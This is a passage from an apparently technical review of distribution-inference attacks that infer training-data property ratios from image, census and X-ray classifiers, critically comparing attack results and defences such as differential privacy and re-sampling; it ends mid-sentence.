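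PIN clearly beat the KL attack twice, which also shows a limit of the KL attack. For models trained with 50% and 20% wavy-haired people, PIN was right 92.0% of the time and the KL attack 56.8%. The models' parameters clearly reflected the share of wavy-haired people, but either their predictions on the probes hardly did, or the KL attack failed to detect the difference. The probes were random photographs, so an adversary who chose them more carefully might do better.

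A white-box adversary could try both attacks on held-out shadow models and use whichever works better for each property. If they always chose the better attack, their average accuracy over the twelve pairs would be 87.2%.

### Correlation between the task and the property

It seems natural that a model should leak more about a property that helps it with its task. If women smile more often than men in the training photographs, a smile detector has a reason to pay attention to sex. Suri and colleagues tested this by choosing four CelebA pairs with increasing correlation between the task and the property:

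| Correlation | Task | Property | KL accuracy | PIN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0 | Open mouth | Wavy hair | 62.1% | 86.1% |
| about 0.14 | Smile | Women | 85.3% | 68.4% |
| about 0.28 | Sex | Young | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| about 0.42 | Open mouth | High cheekbones | 76.7% | 88.6% |

They saw no clear trend in the KL results, and noted that Zhang and colleagues hadn't found one either. But they concluded that the risk is non-trivial whenever the correlation is not zero.

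Four points are too few to show whether there is a trend. The correlation between the first column and the KL accuracies is 0.52, but its 95% confidence interval, calculated with the usual approximation, runs from about −0.9 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with almost any relationship. The task also changes from row to row. The two lowest KL accuracies both belong to victims that detect an open mouth, at opposite ends of the correlation scale, so the differences in KL accuracy could be due to the task and unrelated to correlation.

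A model can also leak a property that is uncorrelated with the label. PIN inferred the share of wavy hair with 86.1% accuracy, although Suri and colleagues reason that a model has no use for an uncorrelated property and so shouldn't learn it. None of the three sources of leakage that Hartmann and colleagues identified requires an overall correlation between the property and the label.

A better test would keep the task and the property fixed and vary only the correlation between them. For example, one could resample the photographs so that smiling is equally common among men and women in one version and much more common among women in another. Using five or six levels of correlation and several tasks would make a trend much easier to see.

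In the experiment with hand X-rays, swapping the task and the property leaves their correlation unchanged. The KL attack's mean accuracy was 94.5% when the victim predicted age and the adversary inferred the share of girls, and 99.8% when the victim predicted sex and the adversary inferred the age ratio. Suri and colleagues suggest that the choice of task and property may matter more than the correlation between them.

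The swap shows that correlation alone doesn't determine how much a model leaks, but not whether the new task or the new property made the difference, because both changed. PIN's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 75.2% while the KL attack's rose, so which version leaks more depends on the attack. The victims that predicted sex were right only 65.8% of the time, yet the KL attack almost always identified the age ratio in their training data, so a model can be poor at its task and still reveal a great deal about its training distribution.

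### Replications and later attacks

No independent group appears to have repeated this benchmark, not even Waheed and colleagues, whose software library includes the attack. Independent researchers have worked on other black-box attacks, and their results allow some indirect comparisons.

The most relevant paper is *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (June 2025), which strengthens a ZTO-style attack with adversarial examples, inputs altered just enough to change a model's prediction. The adversary adds noise to each probe until the predicted class changes, then measures the distance between the original probe and the altered one. The idea is that models trained on different ratios have different class boundaries, so the distances should differ. The adversary then trains a meta-classifier on both the distances and the model's outputs.

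The experiments used three image data sets, with three network architectures for each. The two candidate ratios were 2:8 and 5:5, equivalent to the proportions 0.2 and 0.5 in the earlier benchmark.

| Data set | Property | Accuracy without distances | Accuracy with distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Arched eyebrows | 51–54% | 60–63% |
| CIFAR10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) | Animals | 85–89% | 91–96% |
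| Places (photographs of scenes) | Indoor scenes | 62–75% | 75–83% |

Accuracy rose in all nine combinations, by almost 8 percentage points on average. Each figure is based on only 100 models, so chance could explain a single gain of a few points, but it is unlikely to explain gains in all nine. On CIFAR10 with one architecture, accuracy rose from 89% to 96% with 100 shadow models, and the researchers estimate that matching this without the distances would take at least 300 more. However, the search takes repeated queries for every probe, while the KL attack needs one.

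The high scores on CIFAR10 and Places are probably partly due to the choice of property. An image's class determines whether it shows an animal or an indoor scene, so changing the ratio changes how common each class is in the training data, which directly affects a classifier's predictions. On CelebA, the property was arched eyebrows, which were not part of the classification task, and the basic attack barely beat guessing.

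This last result agrees with the earlier benchmark, in which ZTO scored between 50.0% and 57.6% on CelebA at the same two ratios. The agreement is some independent evidence that such attacks are weak on these photographs and that ZTO's low scores in the benchmark weren't simply the result of running it badly. Even with the added distances, the newer attack reached only 63%, while the KL attack scored between 84.6% and 89.6% on three of its four CelebA pairs and 56.8% on the fourth. But the tasks, properties and architectures differed, so these numbers don't establish which attack is stronger. An adversary could also combine the two ideas by comparing the victim's distances with those of the two families of shadow models, as the KL attack does with predictions, without a meta-classifier.

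Training shadow models faster could also help, since the KL attack was still improving on some data sets at 400 models per candidate. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* proposes training one large network with interchangeable parts, so that each route through the parts serves as a separate shadow model. In a membership inference attack on an image classifier, this cut the time from 16 hours to 4 and hardly changed the results. It might not work as well for the KL attack, which is sensitive to how much the models within a family vary, because models that share parts may vary less than separately trained ones.

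## Experiments with a less informed adversary

In the benchmark, the adversary knew the victim's architecture, saw full prediction vectors and had data from the same source as the victim's. An outsider may have none of these advantages. Suri and colleagues repeated parts of the benchmark with an adversary that did not know the architecture or did not see full prediction vectors, but always had data from the same source. Accuracies in this section are averages over the same range of ratios as before, except where the text names two ratios.

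### A different architecture

In the experiments on the share of women in Census19, the researchers trained victim and shadow models of four types: a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees), a linear model, a two-layer perceptron (a plain neural network), and a three-layer perceptron. The table gives the attack's accuracy in per cent for all 16 combinations of victim and shadow model types.

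| Victim | Random forest shadow models | Linear shadow models | Two-layer shadow models | Three-layer shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.1 | 78.9 | 86.7 | 85.6 |
| Linear model | 93.2 | 100.0 | 76.4 | 80.8 |
| Two-layer perceptron | 69.7 | 56.6 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
| Three-layer perceptron | 69.3 | 56.3 | 82.2 | 81.1 |

Suri and colleagues class the random forest and the linear model as low-capacity, meaning that they can fit only simpler patterns, and the perceptrons as high-capacity. The attack's accuracy averages 86.9% when the capacities of the victim and shadow models match and 72.7% when they don't. It averages 87.1% against low-capacity victims and 72.6% against perceptrons, so simple victims seem to leak more.

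Both gaps come almost entirely from adversaries with simple shadow models, who average 91.8% against simple victims and only 63.0% against perceptrons. Adversaries with perceptron shadow models average 82% against either group, so they gain almost nothing from the victim's simplicity. A simple victim leaks more to an adversary who imitates it well, since the best attack reaches 95.1% on random forests and 100% on linear models but less than 83% on perceptrons.

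An adversary who doesn't know the architecture should choose the three-layer perceptron, because its accuracy never falls below 80.8% in this grid, while the linear model's falls to 56.3%. Capacity is also a doubtful way to group the models, because linear shadow models did worse against random forests than perceptrons did, even though linear models and random forests are in the same group.

The perfect score for linear models attacking linear models probably has two causes. First, there is usually one best solution when training a linear model, so two such models differ only because their data differ, while perceptrons also vary with their random starting weights. Second, a linear model can't fit income exactly, and the approximation it learns depends on its training data. This is the second of the three sources of leakage that Hartmann and colleagues identified.

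The grid also helps interpret an older result. Chase and colleagues found that their poisoning attack became less accurate as the victim model became more complex, but their adversary always used logistic regression, so part of the drop may have come from the growing mismatch between the two models.

A mismatch between the victim and the shadow models harms the attack because the adversary picks the nearer family of shadow models even when the victim resembles neither. Suppose that on some probes the G₀ shadow models predict 0.60 and the G₁ shadow models predict 0.64. A victim with another architecture might be more confident, predicting 0.70 if trained on G₀(D) and 0.74 if trained on G₁(D). Both predictions are nearer to 0.64, so the adversary answers "1" in either case. Calibrating the cut-off on held-out shadow models would not help, because they lack the victim's extra confidence. On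 probes where the G₁ models give the lower prediction, the same overconfidence favours G₀, so the errors may partly cancel. An adversary could also train several types of shadow model and keep the type whose predictions come closest to the victim's under either distribution, but Suri and colleagues did not try this.

In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) used model extraction instead. Their adversary submits images to the victim and trains shadow models on its outputs to copy it. The attack then uses a trained classifier rather than the KL comparison. The victims were ResNet34 networks, and the shadow models were either ResNet34 or VGG11, an older design. The candidate ratios were very close, either 0.45 and 0.55 or 0.475 and 0.525.

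| Data set | Ratios | Independent shadow models | VGG11 copies | ResNet34 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.45 and 0.55 | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| CelebA | 0.475 and 0.525 | 55.0% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| UTKFace (photographs of faces) | 0.45 and 0.55 | 55.0% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| UTKFace | 0.475 and 0.525 | 45.5% | 88.0% | 92.5% |

Copies with the wrong architecture did almost as well as copies with the right one. If this holds for the KL attack, an adversary could largely ignore the architecture. But a copy of the victim also reproduces the effects of the victim's training ratio, and the adversary needs shadow models for both candidate ratios. The description of the experiment does not explain how copies of one victim were used to represent the ratio it was not trained on, so the large gains are hard to interpret. The independent shadow models are also a noisy baseline, since their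 accuracy on CelebA had a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points over five runs.

### A different feature extractor

Developers often train only a small model on top of a feature extractor, a pre-trained network such as the DenseNet in the X-ray experiments, because this needs less data and computing time. If the extractor is popular, the adversary may guess which one the victim uses. Suri and colleagues tested the case where the adversary uses an extractor and the victim does not.

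For the hand X-rays, the adversary used shadow models to infer the share of girls in the data. These models were either two-layer perceptrons or support vector machines (SVMs), and they took DenseNet features as input.

| Victim | Perceptron shadow models | SVM shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet features and perceptron | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| DenseNet features and SVM | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| Whole DenseNet trained on the X-rays | 88.0% | 94.4% |

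Average accuracy fell from 96.7% with a shared extractor to 91.2% without one, but the first average includes the SVM victims, which were especially easy to attack. Against perceptron victims with the shared extractor, the average was 93.8%, so the drop is 2.6 points rather than 5.5 when only neural networks are compared. For an adversary with SVM shadow models, accuracy rose slightly, from 93.0% to 94.4%. Suri and colleagues suggest that SVMs are less likely to overfit than perceptrons. Their adversary never trained a whole DenseNet, so there is no figure for a fully informed attack on the victims in the last row.

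The test on CelebA is cleaner because the victim models stayed the same. They were smile detectors trained from scratch, and the adversary inferred the share of women in their training data. When the adversary replaced matching shadow models with small networks trained on features from FaceNet, a face-recognition model, inference accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.0%. The new shadow models were also worse at detecting smiles, with about 82% accuracy instead of 92%. Recognising people requires ignoring their expressions, so FaceNet may discard much of the information a smile detector needs. The loss might be smaller with a feature extractor better suited to detecting smiles.

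### Labels without probabilities

Suri and colleagues mention two commercial image services that return scores for only the 10 or 20 most likely classes. They tested the harder case in which the victim returns a single label, clipped to 0.01 or 0.99 as described earlier. The last column of the table repeats the earlier scores of the Threshold Test, which also needs only labels from the victim.

| Data set and property | Full probabilities | Labels only | Labels of 10 noisy copies | Threshold Test |
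|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, women | 82.5% | 77.3% | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| CelebA, women | 85.3% | 77.8% | 79.3% | 55.4% |
| RSNA Bone Age, age | 99.8% | 96.3% | 97.1% | 68.5% |

The losses of 5.2 points on Census19 and 7.5 on CelebA are too large to call negligible, though Suri and colleagues use that word for most cases. The label-only attack still beat the Threshold Test by 16 to 28 points. It also beat ZTO on all three pairs, even though ZTO had access to full probabilities.

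On CelebA, the attack's accuracy hardly changed when the alternative to 0.5 was an extreme ratio such as 0.0, 0.1 or 1.0, and fell most at ratios such as 0.2 and 0.8. Models trained on very different data disagree on many labels, but smaller differences in the data may change a probability, for example from 0.70 to 0.65, without changing the label.

The noisy copies recover some of this detail. A small change to an input often flips the label near the boundary between two classes but rarely does so far from it. The share of each label among a probe's 10 copies therefore gives a rough estimate of the victim's probability for that label. The estimate can take only 11 values, and its standard error can be as high as 0.16. It also depends on the strength of the noise, which the paper does not state. If the noise is too weak, a probe's copies all get the same label and the extra queries add no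 information.

The copies recovered 3.2 of the 5.2 points lost on Census19, but only 1.5 of 7.5 on CelebA and 0.8 of 3.5 on the X-rays. They require ten times as many queries. Copies of census records may also describe impossible people, because features such as occupation are categories, and a real service might reject such inputs. An adversary with 10,000 queries could instead submit 10,000 different probes once each, without needing to know their labels. The researchers do not compare the two options.

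All three label-only tests used victim models with two classes. Reducing the output of a 20-class hospital model to a label would remove much more information. The researchers also did not test an adversary who sees only labels and has to guess the architecture, who could do worse than either experiment suggests.

### Fewer or cheaper shadow models

An adversary may also lack the computing power to train 100 shadow models. Suri and colleagues varied the number per candidate from 5 to 400.

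| Data set and property | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, women | 73.0% | 76.5% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 86.4% | 89.7% |
| Census19, white | 77.2% | 79.3% | 81.3% | 83.7% | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| CelebA, women | 73.9% | 78.6% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| RSNA Bone Age, age | 97.3% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Five shadow models per candidate are enough for the X-rays and give a useful attack on the other data sets. Quadrupling the number of models halves the random error in each family's average divergence. Going from 100 to 400 models raised accuracy by 3.3 points when inferring the share of women in Census19, but by only 0.5 points for the share of white people. In the second case, most of the remaining mistakes probably come from variation among the victims or from a bias in the attack, and more shadow models can't remove either.

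*Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025), which proposes training many shadow models as routes through one large network (a mixture of experts), includes a small test of distribution inference. The researchers trained separate networks for each candidate ratio of a census data set and compared them with 32 ordinary shadow models per ratio. Training time fell from 12.8 hours to 0.9. For the share of Black people, with ratios of 0.05 and 0.15, accuracy was 84.4% with shared models and 85.9% with ordinary ones. For the share of women, with ratios of 0.3 and 0.5, both methods were close to guessing, at 52.4% and 51.3%, so that comparison provides little evidence about the quality of the shared models.

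They used an attack that fits a normal distribution to each candidate's confidence scores and chooses the candidate that makes the victim's scores more likely, rather than the KL attack. The difference matters because their training method penalises pairs of routes for making similar predictions. The penalty keeps the shadow models varied, but it also lets the adversary's settings partly determine how much they vary. This could bias the KL attack if the two candidates' networks vary by different amounts.

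Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models*, save time in another way. They train a few shadow models normally, alter some records in each training set, and estimate how the parameters would have changed:

θ′ ≈ θ − (1/n) · H⁻¹ · (sum of gradients on altered records − sum of gradients on original records)

Here θ stands for the original parameters, θ′ for the estimated ones and n for the number of training records. A gradient measures how a record's loss changes with the parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The formula replaces a full training run with one calculation. Its derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which has only one minimum, but the loss of a neural network generally isn't strictly convex.

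To change the property ratio, Yang and colleagues overwrite values in the property's column, and sometimes in other, randomly chosen columns. This does not reproduce the candidate distributions of the inference game. If the adversary changes "male" to "female" in a man's record, the record keeps his occupation and working hours, whereas G₁(D) would contain more records of actual women. The estimated shadow models would therefore not reflect any leak through such related features. The method also requires a table with a column for the property. Yang and colleagues use the method to train a classifier on shadow models' outputs or parameters, so it too remains untested with the KL attack.

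### Unrepresentative data

Suri and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary always has data from the right underlying distribution, and that this is often unrealistic. They leave adversaries with weaker data to future work.

The surfboard example shows why it matters. Suppose the candidates are that 80% or 50% of the shop's customers live in the northern hemisphere. If demand in the adversary's data is as seasonal as before (6% in summer and 2% in winter), shadow models predict 5.2% for July under the first candidate and 4.0% under the second. But suppose that demand at the victim's shop is less seasonal, with northern customers buying at 4.4% in July and 3.6% in January, and southern customers the reverse. If 80% of the shop's customers are northern, its model predicts

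0.8 × 4.4% + 0.2 × 3.6% = 4.24%

This is much closer to 4.0% than to 5.2%, so the adversary answers "50%". The adversary gives the same wrong answer for January. If the true share is 50%, the victim predicts 4.0% and the adversary also answers "50%", so the attack is right half the time. Weak seasons and an even mix of customers have the same effect on the predictions, so more probes or shadow models would not help the adversary tell them apart.

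Nobody appears to have tested the KL attack under such a mismatch. The closest experiments concern membership inference and use CINIC-10, a dataset of images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) trained victim models on the ImageNet part and shadow models on the CIFAR-10 part, and all the standard attacks became significantly less accurate. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) also reports a noticeable drop when the two sides' data came from different distributions. Distribution inference may be even more sensitive, because the adversary is looking for a difference between distributions, and an accidental difference between the adversary's data and the victim's can be larger than that.

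Matching the overall statistics may not be enough either. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025), a study of attacks that guess a missing field in a person's record, argues that an outsider is unlikely to obtain data that match the victim's in detail. In one experiment, the adversary's data had the same overall correlation as the training data but different correlations within occupations. A similar mismatch could make a shadow model less reliable even if the adversary's sample has the right share of women and the right average income.

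Yang and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an example of two banks. Shadow models trained on Bank A's customers may behave differently from Bank B's model because the customers differ. Their remedy gives more weight to the shadow models whose outputs or parameters most resemble those of the victim's model. It assumes that the adversary's data can produce models like the victim's. In the surfboard example, the data can't produce such models with the right label. The shadow models closest to the victim's are those trained on 50% northern customers, so giving them more weight would reinforce the mistake. Yang and colleagues' main experiment randomly divides 45,211 records from one Portuguese bank between the victim and the adversary, rather than using data from two banks.

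Duddu and colleagues instead gave the adversary better data. An accomplice with access to the victim's gradients, as in federated learning, reconstructed some of the victim's training images, and the adversary used them to replace part of the shadow models' data. When the reconstructed images made up 75% of that data, accuracy on CelebA rose from 63.4% to 87.7% for distinguishing ratios of 0.5 and 0.9, and from 60.5% to 71.1% for ratios of 0.5 and 0.1. On UTKFace, it rose from about 60% to about 75% in both comparisons.

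The original data already came from the same collection as the victim's records, so these gains measure the benefit of overlap with those records. They don't measure how much an adversary loses by using data from elsewhere. The experiment's description mentions only victims trained at a ratio of 0.5. If there were no others, an attack that always answered "0.5" would have scored 100%, and part of the gain could come from a growing bias towards that answer.

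### When neither candidate is true

Even with perfect data, the adversary's candidates may not include the true share of northern customers. If the candidates are 20% and 50%, with the original seasonal demand, the shadow models predict 2.8% and 4.0% for July. Ignoring random variation, the two KL divergences are equal when the victim predicts 3.38%, which corresponds to a northern share of about 35%. The attack therefore selects 20% when the true share is below that point and 50% when it is above. Near 35%, small random differences between models determine which candidate it selects.

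The attack can choose a wrong candidate by a wide margin. If the true share is 20%, the victim predicts 2.8%, and the difference between the two divergences is 0.0023 in favour of 20%. If the shop has no northern customers, the victim predicts 2.0% and the difference rises to 0.0065, almost three times as large, even though 20% is wrong. Voting has the same problem, since nearly every pair of shadow models would vote for 20%.

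The candidate distributions can also differ from the real training data in something other than a ratio. Naidu gives the example of an insurer that wants to know whether a hospital trained its sepsis model on intensive-care or emergency patients. The intensive-care patients are older, more seriously ill and more likely to have a positive label. If the hospital had instead used records from a ward for elderly patients, the attack might return "intensive care" only because those patients are old.

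Training shadow models at more ratios would narrow the gaps between candidates, but each added ratio would require 50 more models. The adversary could also check how far the victim is from the family it supposedly belongs to. In the example with no northern customers, the victim's divergence from the 20% models is 0.0015, but it should be close to zero if the victim belongs to that family. If held-out shadow models are almost never that far from their own family, the adversary should reject both candidates. The same check could reveal a wrong architecture or unsuitable data, but the adversary would not know which assumption had failed. The check would also miss some errors. In the example with weak seasons, the victim's predictions are so close to those of the 50% models that ordinary variation could hide the difference.

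## Experiments on defended models

A defence usually changes how the trainer builds the victim, so the victim no longer resembles shadow models trained in the ordinary way. As with an unfamiliar architecture, this mismatch can lower the attack's accuracy even if the victim leaks as much information as before. A fair test therefore also needs an informed adversary, who knows about the defence and applies it to the shadow models. Suri and colleagues ran such a test for differential privacy and under-sampling. Below, the shadow models are undefended unless otherwise noted, and accuracies are averages over the same range of ratios as before.

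### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a training procedure's result can depend on any one record. Let Z and Z′ be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let R be any set of possible models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr(train(Z) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · Pr(train(Z′) ∈ R) + δ

A smaller privacy budget ε means stronger protection, and δ allows a small chance that the guarantee fails. The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which caps the size of each record's gradient at every training step and adds random noise to the sum.

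The guarantee is strong for one record. Ignoring δ, an adversary deciding between Z and Z′ is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1.0 and 53% for ε = 0.12. A property ratio depends on far more records. Changing a training set of 10,000 people from 50% to 20% women means replacing 3,000 records. If k records differ, the guarantee holds only with kε in place of ε. Even at ε = 0.12, it allows the adversary 99% accuracy once 39 records differ, so it gives practically no protection when 3,000 differ.

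A trainer could protect all 3,000 records as a group, but this would require an enormous amount of noise. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2023) notes that such group guarantees generally leave useful results only if the group is small compared with the data set.

The noise might still hide a ratio in practice, even though it isn't guaranteed to. Suri and colleagues tested this on Census19 by inferring the share of women. The figures in brackets are mean n_leaked values.

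| Victim's training | Accuracy at predicting income | Attack with ordinary shadow models | Attack with shadow models trained like the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 77.9% | 82.5% (4.2) | same |
| ε = 1.0 | 77.0% | 69.3% (0.6) | 86.4% (2.9) |
| ε = 0.12 | 75.6% | 73.4% (0.8) | 91.5% (4.8) |

Differential privacy seems to help against an adversary whose shadow models are trained without it. But the stricter privacy budget protected less than the looser one, the opposite of what we would expect if the privacy noise were hiding the ratio. When the adversary trained the shadow models with the same budget as the victim, the attack did better than on undefended victims. Organisations that release differentially private models often publish the budget, so an adversary may well know it.

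Suri and colleagues had considered two explanations for the initial drop. The noisy victims might have learned less about the population, or they might only have stopped resembling the shadow models. The results favour the second explanation, because the victims with ε = 0.12 were the worst at predicting income but leaked the most to the informed adversary. It is unclear why they leaked more than undefended models. Capping gradients and adding noise may keep a network from fitting fine detail, so that it behaves like a simpler model. Simple victims also leaked the most in the architecture experiments, if the adversary imitated them well. The test covers only one property of one data set.

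A higher mean accuracy does not always come with a higher mean n_leaked. Mean accuracy is 3.9 points higher for the informed attack at ε = 1.0 than for the undefended victims, but mean n_leaked is lower, at 2.9 compared with 4.2. A few almost perfect results can cause this. For example, an attack that is 99.9% accurate for ratios of 0.5 and 0.9, and 60% accurate for 0.5 and 0.6, would have an average accuracy of 80% and an average n_leaked of 4.8. An attack that scores 95% and 75% on the same pairs would average 85% accuracy but an n_leaked of only 2.2. Differential privacy may have had a similar effect by making the easiest comparisons slightly less certain and the hard ones easier.

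Naidu also found little protection, using a different measure. A model trained only on men's records was 14.3 percentage points less accurate for one sex than for the other. With DP-SGD, the gap was between 13.2 and 13.8 points, depending on the privacy budget. DP-SGD adds noise that masks individual records, but the model is still trained only on men's.

### Noisy labels and adversarial training

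Ganju and colleagues had suggested flipping some of the training labels at random. In a two-class task, if the trainer flips a share r of them, the ideal prediction for an input changes from p to

r + (1 − 2r) · p

Every prediction moves towards 50%, and the difference between any two is multiplied by 1 − 2r. In the surfboard example, the July predictions for mostly northern and mostly southern customers were 5.2% and 2.8%. With r = 0.2 they become 23.1% and 21.7%, so the gap falls from 2.4 percentage points to 1.4.

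| Data set and property | Labels flipped | Task accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, women | none | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Census19, women | 20% | 77.3% | 78.9% |
| Census19, women | 40% | 74.9% | 70.0% |
| CelebA, women | none | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| CelebA, women | 20% | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| RSNA Bone Age, age | none | 65.8% | 99.8% |
| RSNA Bone Age, age | 20% | 64.3% | 95.7% |

Flipping 20% of the labels reduced task accuracy only slightly, but the attack remained strong. Flipping 40% on Census19 weakened the attack more, though it still did well when the alternative to 0.5 was below 0.2 or above 0.8. On CelebA, flipping 40% left the smile detector only slightly better than guessing.

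Suri and colleagues did not test an adversary who also flips labels in the shadow models' training data. Such an adversary would probably recover some of the lost accuracy, because part of the drop must come from comparing victims with shadow models whose predictions are further from 50%. An adversary who knows r could also correct the victim's outputs by subtracting r and dividing by 1 − 2r. This would magnify random errors in the outputs, fivefold at r = 0.4, so label noise may offer some real protection at that level.

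Adversarial training is meant to protect a model against inputs altered to fool it. The trainer slightly alters each training image in whatever way most confuses the model, and trains the model to classify it correctly anyway. Suri and colleagues reasoned that this might discourage a model from picking up patterns unrelated to its task, including those that reveal the property. They tried it on CelebA, varying the largest change allowed to any colour value on a scale from 0 to 255.

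| Largest change | Smile detection accuracy | Attack on share of women | Attack on share of young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.6% | 85.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 90.4% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| 8 | 88.5% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| 16 | 75.7% | 58.9% | 83.6% |

The last column concerns victims that predict sex instead of smiles. For both kinds of victim, moderate adversarial training made the attack more accurate. Suri and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model rely more on features that matter to the task, and that sex and age are related to these tasks. The attack's accuracy on the smile detectors fell sharply only at the strongest setting, where the detectors performed poorly and inconsistently, with a standard deviation of 12 points in their task accuracy. The share of young people remained easy to infer even at that setting.

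### Training for too short or too long a time

A trainer might try to hide the training distribution by stopping early, before the model has learned much. Suri and colleagues tested this by attacking victim models after different numbers of epochs, or passes through the training data. They normally chose the model that did best on held-out validation data, but here they continued training past that point.

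In most cases the attack was accurate after the victim models had trained for one epoch, although they needed several to become good at their task. A likely reason is that a network learns broad averages first. If women smile more often than men in the photographs, the overall share of smiles depends on the share of women, and a partly trained smile detector may already reflect that share. Stopping training early would therefore produce a worse model without hiding the ratio of women to men.

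Leakage fell once the CelebA smile detectors began to overfit, meaning that they learned peculiarities of their training images that don't carry over to new ones. Overfitting is a bad defence, though, because it makes membership inference easier. An overfitted model treats the records it was trained on differently from other records, so the trainer would be protecting a statistic about the training data while making it easier to find out whose records are in it.

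It is unclear whether the leak itself had disappeared, because Suri and colleagues do not report an attack using shadow models overfitted to the same degree as the target model.

### Re-sampling the training data

A trainer who knows which property to hide can change the training data so that its ratio no longer reflects the original. Suppose a trainer has 10,000 records, 70% of them from women. Under-sampling discards 4,000 of the women's records at random, leaving 3,000 from women and 3,000 from men. Over-sampling keeps every record and duplicates men's records until there are 7,000 from each group. A variant for images adds slightly altered copies instead of exact duplicates.

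In these experiments, the adversary had to tell whether a data set was balanced from the start or the trainer had balanced it. Both defences brought the attack close to guessing.

| Data set and property | No defence | Under-sampling | Over-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, women | 82.5% | 56.7% | 51.9% |
| CelebA, women | 85.3% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| RSNA Bone Age, age | 99.8% | 59.1% | 60.2% |

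Task accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. Suri and colleagues tried adding altered copies only on CelebA, where it kept task accuracy at 91.7% but left the attack's accuracy at 61.0%.

Some individual results were stronger than the averages. On the X-rays, with original ratios of 0.5 and 0.2, the attack was still right 73.4% of the time after under-sampling and 70.4% after over-sampling. The comparison with undefended models is also not quite fair. The undefended averages include ratios of 0 and 1, which are the easiest to detect, but a trainer with no women's records can't balance the data by discarding or duplicating records. Suri and colleagues do not explain how they handled these two ratios.

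Re-sampling can also change a model's performance on other groups. On Census19, Suri and colleagues balanced the sexes and measured the effect on white and non-white people. Precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds) changed by 2% or less, but not equally for the two groups. On the X-rays, precision changed by as much as 20%, in opposite directions for different groups. On CelebA the effects were negligible. The defence protects only the property that the trainer balances. Balancing men and women doesn't hide the share of young people, and balancing many properties at once by under-sampling could leave little data.

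### An adversary who copies the re-sampling

Under-sampling hides the ratio but changes the size of the training set. If a share α of n records comes from women, the balanced set contains

2 · min(α, 1 − α) · n

records. With 10,000 records to begin with, an original share of 50% leaves all of them and a share of 20% leaves 4,000. A model trained on 4,000 records will usually differ from one trained on 10,000, so an adversary who knows about the defence can still look for a trace of the original ratio. Size alone would not distinguish 20% women from 80%, since both leave 4,000 records, but the experiments always compared a ratio with 0.5.

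Suri and colleagues tried two informed attacks. In the first, the adversary under-samples the shadow models' training data exactly as the victim's trainer did, then runs the KL attack. The second uses membership inference. The adversary knows some records from the original data, equally many from each group, and tests which are still in the training set. If all 100 known men are still there but only 25 of 100 known women, the trainer kept about a quarter of the women. The original data must then have had four women for every man, which means it was 80% women.

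| Data set and property | Ordinary KL attack | KL attack with copied under-sampling | Membership-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census19, women | 56.7% | 80.4% | 57.1% |
| CelebA, women | 53.7% | 64.7% | 50.0% |
| RSNA Bone Age, age | 59.1% | 50.0% | 65.9% |

On Census19, the adversary recovered almost all of the attack's lost accuracy by copying the defence, so the defence had worked mainly because the adversary didn't know about it. Copying the defence recovered some accuracy on CelebA, but it made the attack worse on the X-rays, where average accuracy was 50.0%.

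Suri and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it could result from Equation 3's bias against the more varied family of shadow models. Models trained on fewer records vary more, so if under-sampling changes only the spread of the predictions, the adversary may choose the full-data family every time. This is most likely when the training set is already small, as it was for the X-rays. On Census19, the smaller training sets may also have shifted the average prediction, which Equation 3 can detect.

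If this explanation is right, the X-ray models may have been unsafe despite the 50.0% result. The ordinary attack and the membership-based attack both did better than guessing on the same data, so some information remained. A cut-off calibrated on held-out, under-sampled shadow models might recover it.

The membership-based attack is less of a threat for now. It did best on the X-rays, where the adversary knew 500 records per group, or about 15% of the training set, which Suri and colleagues consider unrealistic. They also report mean squared errors for its direct estimates of α, but several are above 1, which is impossible when the true ratio and the estimate both lie between 0 and 1, so the accuracies in the table are safer to use.

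The researchers did not run either informed attack against over-sampling, but they warn that duplicated records could reveal the defence, for example by changing the model's accuracy for each group. The 51.9% on Census19 may therefore be no more reliable than the 56.7% for under-sampling was.

### Fair fine-tuning

In June 2026, Naidu proposed a defence based on a fairness criterion called equalized odds. A model satisfies it if its errors are equally common in both groups. Let A be the person's group (0 or 1), Y the true label and Ŷ the predicted label. The model's unfairness is the larger of two differences, one for each true label y:

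Δ_EO = max over y of | Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y] − Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y] |

The trainer first trains a model on their own data as usual, then continues training it on data from the other candidate distribution, mixed with some of the original data to preserve what the model learned from it. In this second stage the trainer minimises the ordinary loss plus λ · Δ_EO, where Δ_EO is the fairness penalty and λ is its weight, normally 1. The trainer must have labelled data from the other distribution and know which property to protect.

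Naidu's main theorem states that the adversary's advantage satisfies

Adv ≤ Δ_EO · W

where W measures how much the make-up of the groups differs between the candidates:

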